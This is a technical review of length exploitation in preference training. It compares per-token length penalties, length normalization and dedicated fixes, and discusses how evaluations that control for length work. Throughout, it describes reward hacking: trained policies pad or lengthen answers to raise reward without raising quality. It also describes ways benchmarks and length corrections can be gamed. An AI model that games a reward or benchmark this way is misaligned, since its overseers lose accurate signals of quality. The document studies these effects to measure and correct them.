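# Length-exploitation fixes in preference training compared with simple length penalties and length normalization

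## Why models trained on preferences write longer answers

Preference training comes late in building a language model, after developers have trained it on large amounts of text and then on example answers. They collect judgments about which of two answers people like better and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Judges usually choose the adjusted model's answers over the earlier ones. But the answers also tend to get longer, sometimes twice as long, often without a matching gain in quality. Researchers call it length exploitation when training raises the model's score by lengthening answers without improving them.

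Two simple ways to limit answer length are to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each token (a word or part of a word) and to divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Researchers have also built dedicated fixes, including reward models with a separate output for length, training losses with a length term, and reward models corrected so that length counts for less. How much these methods can help depends on which part of training causes the extra length.

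### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out step by step. It starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, the SFT model, which developers get by training a pre-trained model on good example answers. For each prompt $x$ the SFT model writes two answers, and a labeller marks one as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise wins into ratings, links these choices to a hidden score $r$:

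$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are the scores of the two answers to the prompt. The chance that one answer is preferred over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance, and if the gap is 1, the higher-scored answer is preferred about 73% of the time.

A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, learns to estimate this score. It is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and it trains by minimizing

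$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Nothing in this loss separates a good reason for a preference from a bad one. Any property of the text that helps to predict the labels lowers the loss, and length is one of the easiest properties to detect.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy $\pi_\theta$, the model that will actually write answers, to score well:

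$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the SFT model's. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Most of the work discussed here optimizes the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, or with GRPO, a later, related algorithm.

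The objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Because of the exponential, a slight preference for length in the reward can become a strong one in the policy. Suppose the reward model gives 0.002 extra per token to answers that are otherwise equal, and $\beta$ is 0.05. An answer 50 tokens longer then gains 0.1 in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would choose the longer answer only 52.5% of the time, which would be hard to spot in a dataset. At the optimum, however, the longer answer is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the shorter one as it was under the SFT model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. How strongly a given $\beta$ restrains the policy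 therefore depends on the scale of the reward model, so a value chosen for one reward model may not suit another.

### Length in the labels and in the reward

Earlier RLHF papers noticed that answers grew longer and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward model. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains long answers to open questions, compared by human annotators. Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by StackExchange upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote both answers, one of them after being instructed, for example, to be unhelpful.

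| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward-length correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens per answer, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens per answer, after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

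Always picking the longer answer agrees with the labels somewhat more often than a coin toss would. The strength of this preference for longer answers in the labels does not predict how strongly the trained models favor length. The preference is weakest in WebGPT, but of the three datasets, WebGPT's reward model has scores that correlate most strongly with length (averaged over sets of eight answers to the same prompt), and its policy's answers more than double in length. The WebGPT reward model also beats the longer-answer rule by only about six points, compared with seventeen on RLCD, so it seems to have learned little besides length.

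To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each pair over several epochs of training. Most gaps stayed near zero. Pairs with large gaps followed the longer-answer rule in close proportion to the size of the gap, and where the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. A small set of easy, length-biased examples may therefore dominate what the reward model learns. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only marginally more accurate.

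The last row of the table compares answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and calculated the change in average reward within each bucket. They then averaged these changes, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, and called the result the non-length reward gain. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall and by 0.02 within buckets.

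The 2% is unreliable because the two sets of WebGPT answers hardly overlap in length, and few buckets hold enough of both. Singhal and colleagues therefore also ran PPO with $\beta$ at 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept answers shorter, and the WebGPT share rose to 15.1%, which is still small. The Stack figure, by contrast, is probably too high, because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit and PPO could gain little by adding tokens. All of these shares measure reward from the same biased model, so they do not show directly how much better the answers became.

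### A reward that measures only length

If PPO mostly lengthens answers, a reward with no knowledge of quality should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which rises steadily until the answer reaches a target of $L$ tokens and falls after that. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack, and kept the KL term. Simulated annotators (a panel of prompts to OpenAI models that stands in for human judges) then compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's on 500 held-out prompts. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, where ordinary PPO won 58%. On RLCD it won 64% against 63%, and on Stack 59% against 58%. With 500 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about two points, so these differences amount to ties.

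The learned reward models were trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs, yet they added almost nothing over a length-only reward that this evaluation could detect. The result is weaker evidence that the judges liked long answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half of PPO's 230, and won about as often. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Those averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. A length-only reward without the KL term also did worse than the one with it, averaging 167 tokens and winning 53%. They guess that the KL term penalizes repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach its target length with more descriptive text. If so, rewarding length led to answers that really were a little better, at least according to a simulated judge with its own length biases.

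Length can also carry information about quality, so preference training cannot simply treat longer answers as worse. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. After adjustment for the model's identity, formatting and wording, an answer longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning. They decline to call this bias, since a longer answer may be more complete. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a set of human comparisons of outputs written to different levels of quality, the longer output was the higher-quality one in 99.3% of pairs, so a reward model that learned to score length there would have been right nearly every time. A follow-up reversed which output was longer, but it could not cleanly separate length from substance, because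 regenerating a text at a new length may also change its quality.

Whether preference training lengthens answers also depends on the criterion used to label the preferences. Refusals are short and often harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

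### The same growth without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. One might expect it to escape the problem. It starts from the best solution given above and solves that equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}}_{\hat r_\theta(x,y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

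Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two answers' scores. What remains is $\hat r_\theta$, the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to its reference. Putting it in place of the reward model gives the DPO loss,

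$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, as an ordinary classification problem. The policy is now its own reward model, and whatever length preference the pairs teach goes straight into it.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two human-labelled datasets. Preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a Reddit summarization set. Training on these pairs, though they were nearly even in length, produced answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers, as expected from the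 formula for the best policy. On the dialogues, answers reached almost twice the SFT model's length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate under a GPT-4 judge also peaked in that period, while length kept rising. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, though less than PPO did. Answers grew from 59 to 68 tokens on RLCD, 203 to 248 on Stack and 100 to 164 on WebGPT.

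Park and colleagues attribute the growth to extrapolation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data. On the trained policy's own answers, which were on average about twice as long, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Park and colleagues liken this pattern to the one in ordinary reward models. It is less clear that extrapolation explains the bias, because the implicit reward would rise with length to some extent on the policy's own answers in any case. The reward is based on a log-ratio summed over tokens, and on those answers each token adds a non-negative amount on average (the expected value is a KL divergence). *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead attributes the bias to the gradient of the loss, where pairs whose two answers differ greatly in length have an outsized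 influence on the direction of training. The two accounts are compatible, and neither paper's evidence settles how much each contributes.

Only part of DPO's apparent gain comes from length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the Tülu 2 models, an openly released family, before and after DPO. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers with reference answers, DPO raised the win rate by 4.73, 6.47 and 8.33 points at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On a version that controls for length, the gains were 3.20, 5.10 and 6.96 points, or about two thirds to five sixths of the original gains. That is a far larger share than the WebGPT reward gain would have suggested.

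### A bias that can point either way

The problem persists beyond the small models on which researchers first documented it. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, describes answers that kept getting longer because the reward model scored verbose ones higher. Training with GRPO on that score alone made the problem worse, as the policy began generating extra questions and answering them.

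Preference training can also favor short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer (about 171 words) or a padded correct one (about 477 words). An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the preferred answers followed a short template, and ordinary DPO shrank outputs to about 15 words. A length control therefore needs an adjustable strength, and it may also need to favor longer answers in some cases. The right setting depends on the data and the reward model.

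Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, which stopped the policy from learning on two of their three datasets, and rebalanced their preference pairs by length, with mixed results. Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss, a variant known as R-DPO. Plain PPO and DPO have nothing to hold length down, so it is easy to produce shorter answers than they do. A win over that baseline leaves open whether a simple length penalty with one tuned coefficient would have done the same, so a test of what a dedicated fix adds needs to include that penalty too.

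## Comparing methods at the same answer length

A length penalty and a dedicated fix rarely produce answers of the same length, and that difference can determine which method looks better. Most papers score a trained model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Human and model judges both tend to favor long answers, so a method that shortens answers can lower the win rate without making the answers worse.

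### Judges that favor long answers

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different instruction datasets and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their answers. Park and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that GPT-4 prefers longer answers. It is weak evidence of bias on its own, because datasets that teach long, varied answers may also produce better models, and Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens. But they found that GPT-4 clearly disagreed with human annotators about one pair of models. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter one trained only on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), while the annotators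 found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

Changing only the prompt gives a cleaner test. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against itself is 50% by construction. Prompting it to be as concise as possible lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and prompting it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. Some of that 41-point range may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. The request for detail also helped a weaker model, Claude 2.1, whose win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4%.

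AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncontrolled because human judges also favoured longer answers in the data they had analysed. This became a bigger problem once the benchmark was a public leaderboard, because model developers could move up the rankings by making their models wordier. A fix that successfully reduces length exploitation can therefore lower a model's ranking.

### The Pareto-front protocol

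*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a reward model with a separate output for length, proposed comparing methods over a range of answer lengths.

1. Train many policies with each method, varying the settings. For PPO, they searched three learning rates, three clipping ranges (which limit how far one update can move the policy), four values of $\beta$, three limits on the reward and three batch sizes, or up to 324 combinations. They evaluated up to three checkpoints from each run.
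2. Have each policy answer the same prompts, and record the mean length. They used 300 open-ended prompts from the test set of LIMA, an instruction-tuning dataset.
3. Have a judge compare each answer with the SFT model's. GPT-4 rated both answers from 1 to 10, then rated them again in the reverse order, because it favors answers in certain positions. An answer wins if it comes out ahead both times, or once with a tie the other time.
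4. Turn the results into a single score for each policy.
5. Plot score against mean length, keep the best score that each method reached at each length, and compare the resulting curves.

The curve in the last step is the method's Pareto front. If one method's front lies above another's, it scores higher at the same length. The score itself is the Win Score:

$$\text{Win Score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

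Here $n$ is the number of prompts, including those that end in a tie. A policy with 110 wins, 80 losses and 110 ties scores 60, whereas counting each tie as half a win would give it a win rate of 55%. The Win Score therefore doubles the distance from 50, and its values are not comparable with AlpacaEval percentages.

A front covers only the lengths that the runs reach. When Chen and colleagues trained with ReMax, a simpler alternative to PPO, most policies averaged more than 225 tokens, so they added more values of $\beta$ to cover shorter lengths. They gave little weight to results below 210 tokens because the SFT model averaged 220 and shorter answers might be worse.

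The protocol also favors methods with larger searches, because a front consists of the highest scores from many noisy runs. With 300 prompts, the standard error of the Win Score in the example above is about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 10 equally good settings would look about 7 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 11 points better. The real inflation is smaller because all the runs share prompts and baseline answers. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, the ordinary reward model had this advantage, since its runs included reward clipping and a length penalty and used more compute. Their own reward model still had the higher front.

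Matching lengths also reduces the effect of a judge's preference for longer or shorter answers. The GPT-4 prompt in *ODIN* included "level of details" among its rating criteria, which invites a preference for longer answers. The guidelines for the human raters, eight college students, included brevity. Chen and colleagues therefore had the students compare pairs of policies with similar average answer lengths, near 220, 238 and 265 tokens. Policies with equal average lengths can still differ in length on individual prompts, for example when one writes long answers to simple questions and another writes them to hard ones.

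Researchers still compare methods this way. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, varied the strength of three length controls and compared them at the point where answers were about 30% shorter than after training on quality alone. They measured the share of the quality gain that survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{quality only}} - S_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

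where each $S$ is a score averaged over three benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, their own method kept 102.0% of the gain, and two earlier ones, GR³ and GRLC, kept 75.5% and 74.9%. The three compression rates lay between 31.6% and 32.9%, which is close enough that length cannot explain the difference.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Sweeping settings is expensive, and it is impossible when researchers have only a finished model to test. Dubois and colleagues instead correct the win rate after the fact, by estimating what it would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

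$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, and $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, estimated by a joint fit over all the models on the leaderboard. The remaining coefficients are fit separately for each model, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the 805 instructions with $\Delta$ set to zero, which removes the middle term.

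The correction removed most of the effect of the prompts for short or long answers. The baseline model's win rate had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the prompt, and the correction narrowed that to 41.9–51.6%. Claude 2.1 still varied between 18.2% and 30.3%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gives fairly short answers, gained 14.4 points and rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models trained on preferences lost points.

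The same training method can therefore improve one win rate and worsen the other. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that most of the alignment methods it tested raised a small model's raw win rate, while many of them lowered the length-controlled one.

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing instructions where the model's answer was much longer than the baseline's with instructions where it was not. If a model writes longer answers to questions that need them, and wins there on merit, the regression attributes part of the win to length. If a model pads every answer by about the same amount, the length term hardly varies, so the regression has little basis for separating the effect of padding from that of quality. If a model's answers are nearly always much shorter than the baseline's, the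 estimate at equal length extrapolates beyond the data.

Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to short length. A mild penalty on the length coefficient lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% without noticeably changing the scores of ordinary models. They also tested two alternatives to the regression. Averaging the win rates on longer and on shorter answers was far easier to exploit, with a gain of 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference was harder to exploit, with a gain of 3.6 points, but it agreed slightly less well with Chatbot Arena and does not produce a true win rate.

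Whether to compare methods at equal length is partly a matter of judgment. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which covers correctness, toxicity and consistency regardless of length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length. On that account, comparing at equal length gives no credit for useful information that needs more words. It also gives no credit for brevity, even though the fixes are meant to shorten answers. A length-controlled win rate is therefore easier to interpret alongside the average length.

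More recently, Fein and colleagues objected that corrections fitted to data pooled across prompts may not hold when a system chooses among several answers to one prompt, as in best-of-N sampling. Their objection concerns corrections to reward models, but it also applies to AlpacaEval's regression, which uses a single length coefficient per model for all instructions.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored unexpectedly low on the length-controlled benchmark. The paper's explanation is that the length correction probably penalized the model's answers, which were about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. But the correction lowers a wordy model's score only if that model won more often where its answers were longer, so the low score may also mean that training had improved little besides length.

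*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rechecked published AlpacaEval claims with two length controls. One kept only the prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. The other was a logistic adjustment for each model, evaluated at equal length. For one pair of Qwen models, both controls confirmed the raw result under all three judges. For Flash and Flash-Lite, the judge Haiku preferred Flash-Lite on the matched prompts but Flash after the logistic adjustment. Because two reasonable corrections can give different winners, a small difference in length-controlled win rate is not a safe basis for ranking two methods.

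### A worked example

Suppose researchers compare a simple length penalty (method A) with a dedicated fix (method B). The numbers in this example are invented. The SFT model's answers average 220 tokens, and the researchers use 3,000 prompts, which is enough to reliably detect a six-point gap in Win Score but not a one-point gap.

| Run (invented numbers) | Mean tokens | Win Score |
|---|---|---|
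| A, weak penalty | 300 | 72 |
| B, dedicated fix | 230 | 66 |
| A, stronger penalty, same $\beta$ | 230 | 60 |
| A, penalty and $\beta$ searched together | 230 | 65 |

In the first two rows, A leads B by six points, but A's answers are 70 tokens longer and the judge favors long answers. When the researchers strengthen the penalty until A also averages 230 tokens, A's score drops to 60 and B leads by six points. Many papers would end the comparison here and report that the dedicated fix beats a length penalty at equal length.

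The last row shows why that would be premature. The researchers had chosen $\beta$ when it was the main limit on length. Once the penalty limits length, they can lower $\beta$ and let the policy move further from the SFT model in ways that improve its answers. Park and colleagues similarly found that DPO runs with a low $\beta$ and a length term matched the average length of runs at $\beta = 0.5$ and won more often. With both settings tuned, A reaches 65, and B's remaining lead is too small to measure. B might still be the better choice if it needs less tuning, but that wouldn't mean it produces better answers.

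### Four tests of a fair comparison

Four questions decide how much a reported gain over a simple control is worth.

1. Did the researchers run a length penalty or length normalization as a control? A win over another elaborate method does not settle this any more than a win over plain PPO or DPO does. Weng and colleagues compared their method with GR³ and GRLC, but not with a fixed penalty per token, so their result leaves the value of the simplest control open.

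2. Did they search the control's settings as thoroughly as their own method's? This means a similar number of runs, and a search over $\beta$ as well as over the strength of the penalty. A control with one untuned coefficient makes almost any alternative look good.

3. Did they compare answers of equal length? Overlapping Pareto fronts are the best evidence, followed by single runs with nearly the same mean length. A length-controlled win rate is weaker, because it estimates a comparison that nobody actually ran.

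4. Did they measure quality with something other than the training reward or a length-biased judge? The policy has learned to raise that reward, so a high value may reflect exploitation. Matching lengths takes away most of a judge's length bias but leaves other preferences, such as one for lists, in place. Human ratings at equal length help, as do tests with checkable answers. Weng and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger open model, on a reward model's scores without any length control. Its scores from a GPT-4.1 judge rose from 28.3 to 60.2 on difficult dialogue prompts and from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing. On IFBench, where programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, its score fell from 53.0 to 40.1.

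## The per-token length penalty

The simplest way to stop a policy from padding its answers is to make every token cost something. Developers leave the reward model as it is and subtract a fixed amount of reward, $\alpha$, for each token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Reinforcement learning then maximizes $r'$ instead of $r$, with the same KL term. A negative $\alpha$ would reward length. Singhal and colleagues mention a precedent in machine translation, where Murray and Chiang (2018) added a reward per word because their systems' outputs were too short.

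### What the penalty does to the best policy

Putting $r'$ into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi'(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\right) \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\cdot\left(e^{-\alpha/\beta}\right)^{|y|}$$

Without the last factor, this would be the best policy for the original reward. Each extra token therefore multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.01$, one token multiplies the weight by about 0.905, and 100 tokens by $e^{-10}$, or about 1/22,000. The penalty on those 100 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.1, a difference that would barely affect a labeller's choice.

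A longer answer can still be favoured if it is better by enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose one answer is 100 tokens longer than another, and labellers would choose it 60% of the time. Its reward is then about 0.41 higher, or 0.31 higher after the penalty, and the best policy still strongly prefers it. But the penalty is the same whatever the reason for the higher reward. If the 0.41 came from the reward model's bias toward length, the policy would still prefer the padded answer, and $\alpha$ would have to be about four times as large to cancel the bias.

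If the unpenalized policy's answers to a prompt have roughly normally distributed lengths with standard deviation $s$, the formula implies that the penalty lowers their mean length by $\alpha s^2/\beta$ tokens. With $\alpha/\beta = 0.1$, that is 40 tokens when $s$ is 20 and 90 tokens when $s$ is 30. A single $\alpha$ therefore shortens answers most on prompts where their lengths vary most, which may not be the prompts with the most padding.

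Actual training can end far from this optimum. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with $\beta = 0.02$ and penalties of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 per token. At the optimum, the strongest penalty would shorten answers by about 100 tokens even if the lengths of answers to a prompt had a spread of only 5 tokens. After 600 steps, answers averaged 204 tokens without a penalty and 170 with the strongest one, a difference of 34. The strongest penalty also had side effects on confidence and factual accuracy. Implementations of GRPO also differ in how they scale the reward and the KL term, so an $\alpha$ that works in one training setup is only a starting point in another.

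### Choosing the coefficient

The most direct method is to train with several values of $\alpha$ and compare the results, as *ODIN* did, but this takes a lot of compute. One of Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs took about 32 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a grid of five values of $\alpha$ and four of $\beta$ would take about 640 GPU-hours for a single dataset.

Singhal and colleagues instead tied the penalty to the spread of the rewards, so that it would adapt to the scale of the reward model:

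$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a training batch, and $N$ is a length in tokens. The added term expands to a constant $\sigma$, which does not change the best policy, minus $\sigma/N$ for each token. So this is the ordinary penalty with $\alpha = \sigma/N$. An answer loses one $\sigma$ for every $N$ tokens, whether it is shorter or longer than $N$, although Singhal and colleagues describe $N$ as a maximum length that PPO should not exceed.

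A third method estimates how much the reward model pays for length and subtracts that amount. It takes a sample of answers, fits a straight line of reward against length, and uses the slope as the penalty:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_L}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reward-length correlation, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of reward and length. The corrected reward has no linear relation to length on that sample, because

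$$\mathrm{Cov}(r-\alpha^*|y|,\;|y|) = \mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|) - \alpha^*\,\mathrm{Var}(|y|) = 0$$

Singhal and colleagues' formula gives a penalty equal to the slope of reward on length only when $N = \sigma_L/\rho$. On WebGPT, where $\rho$ was 0.72 and they set $N$ to 100, this requires a standard deviation in length of about 72 tokens. If lengths varied more than that, their penalty was too strong to match the slope, and if they varied less, it was too weak. *ODIN* makes essentially the same objection, pointing out that removing the correlation requires the covariance of reward and length as well as the spread of the reward. Because this covariance keeps changing during training, Chen and colleagues searched over constant values instead of using a formula.

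Lamparth and colleagues treat subtracting the slope as the standard correction for a single bias. Their regression also includes other features of the answer, such as how confident it sounds. The correction makes the length coefficient exactly zero on the sample used for the fit and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A check for length bias on that sample will therefore always pass, regardless of what the policy later learns.

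### Why a fitted slope goes out of date

The slope is fitted to one set of answers, so it may no longer hold once training changes them. In Park and colleagues' DPO runs, a slope fitted on the training pairs would have been close to zero, but the implicit reward rose clearly with length on the trained policy's own, longer answers.

A curved relation between reward and length makes this worse. In the invented example below, length alone adds one of two amounts to the reward of an answer of $L$ tokens. The first, $0.01L - 0.00002L^2$, levels off as answers get longer, and the second, $0.002L + 0.00002L^2$, accelerates. If the SFT model's answers are spread evenly around 100 tokens, both curves have the same regression slope, 0.006 per token.

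| Reward from length (invented numbers) | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Levelling off, after the penalty | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Accelerating | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Accelerating, after the penalty | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

In both cases the correlation with length after the penalty is zero on the original sample, but the reward still depends on length. When the curve levels off, the corrected reward peaks at 100 tokens. With $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy gives a 100-token answer about 150 times the weight of an equally good 150-token answer, so the penalty in effect sets a target length. When the curve accelerates, 100 tokens is the worst length, and a policy that starts to write longer answers gains more reward as they lengthen, so length exploitation can resume despite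 the penalty.

Refitting the slope on the policy's current answers would help. At a mean of 200 tokens, the new slope would be 0.002 for the first curve and 0.010 for the second. But a straight line still cannot remove the curvature, and the slope includes any real gain in quality that comes with longer answers, so subtracting it removes that gain too. Developers who search for $\alpha$ can stop at a weaker penalty if the answers start to get worse.

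### Singhal and colleagues' test with PPO

Singhal and colleagues tested the penalty alongside three other changes to PPO, on their three datasets. They set $N$ to roughly the SFT model's mean answer length, which was 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. The other changes were:

- **High KL.** They raised $\beta$ to 0.12, since a policy closer to the SFT model should also write answers closer to its length.
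- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted the running mean of the rewards and divided by the running standard deviation.
- **Omitting long outputs.** They dropped answers more than 24 tokens over $N$ and replaced them with random ones from the same batch, so that no update encouraged the long ones.

Each cell gives the mean number of tokens and the share of comparisons won against standard PPO, according to simulated annotators.

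| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72, 44% |
| High KL | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | did not converge | did not converge |

On RLCD, where the penalty worked, it removed 22 of the 35 tokens that PPO had added. The shorter answers won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO's answers, while the SFT model's answers won 37%, so about half of PPO's gain over the SFT model remained. The judge may favor longer answers, so the true loss of quality may be smaller.

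The penalty also did better on RLCD than the other two methods that converged there. The high-KL policy reached the same average reward as the penalized one, 5.20, but its answers averaged 97 tokens, slightly more than with standard PPO. Reward scaling produced answers that averaged 82 tokens and won 41% of comparisons. Differences of one to three points in win rate are within noise, so the penalty's advantage on this dataset is shorter answers of about the same quality.

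On WebGPT, reward scaling was the most successful control. It cut answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers were about even with standard PPO, winning 49% of comparisons. In theory, scaling the reward is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient $\beta$. The run with a high KL coefficient produced answers of similar length, 120 tokens, and won 45% of comparisons. This suggests that the exact value of $\beta$ mattered, and that a finer search might have found a better setting for either method. On Stack, neither control shortened answers by more than eight tokens.

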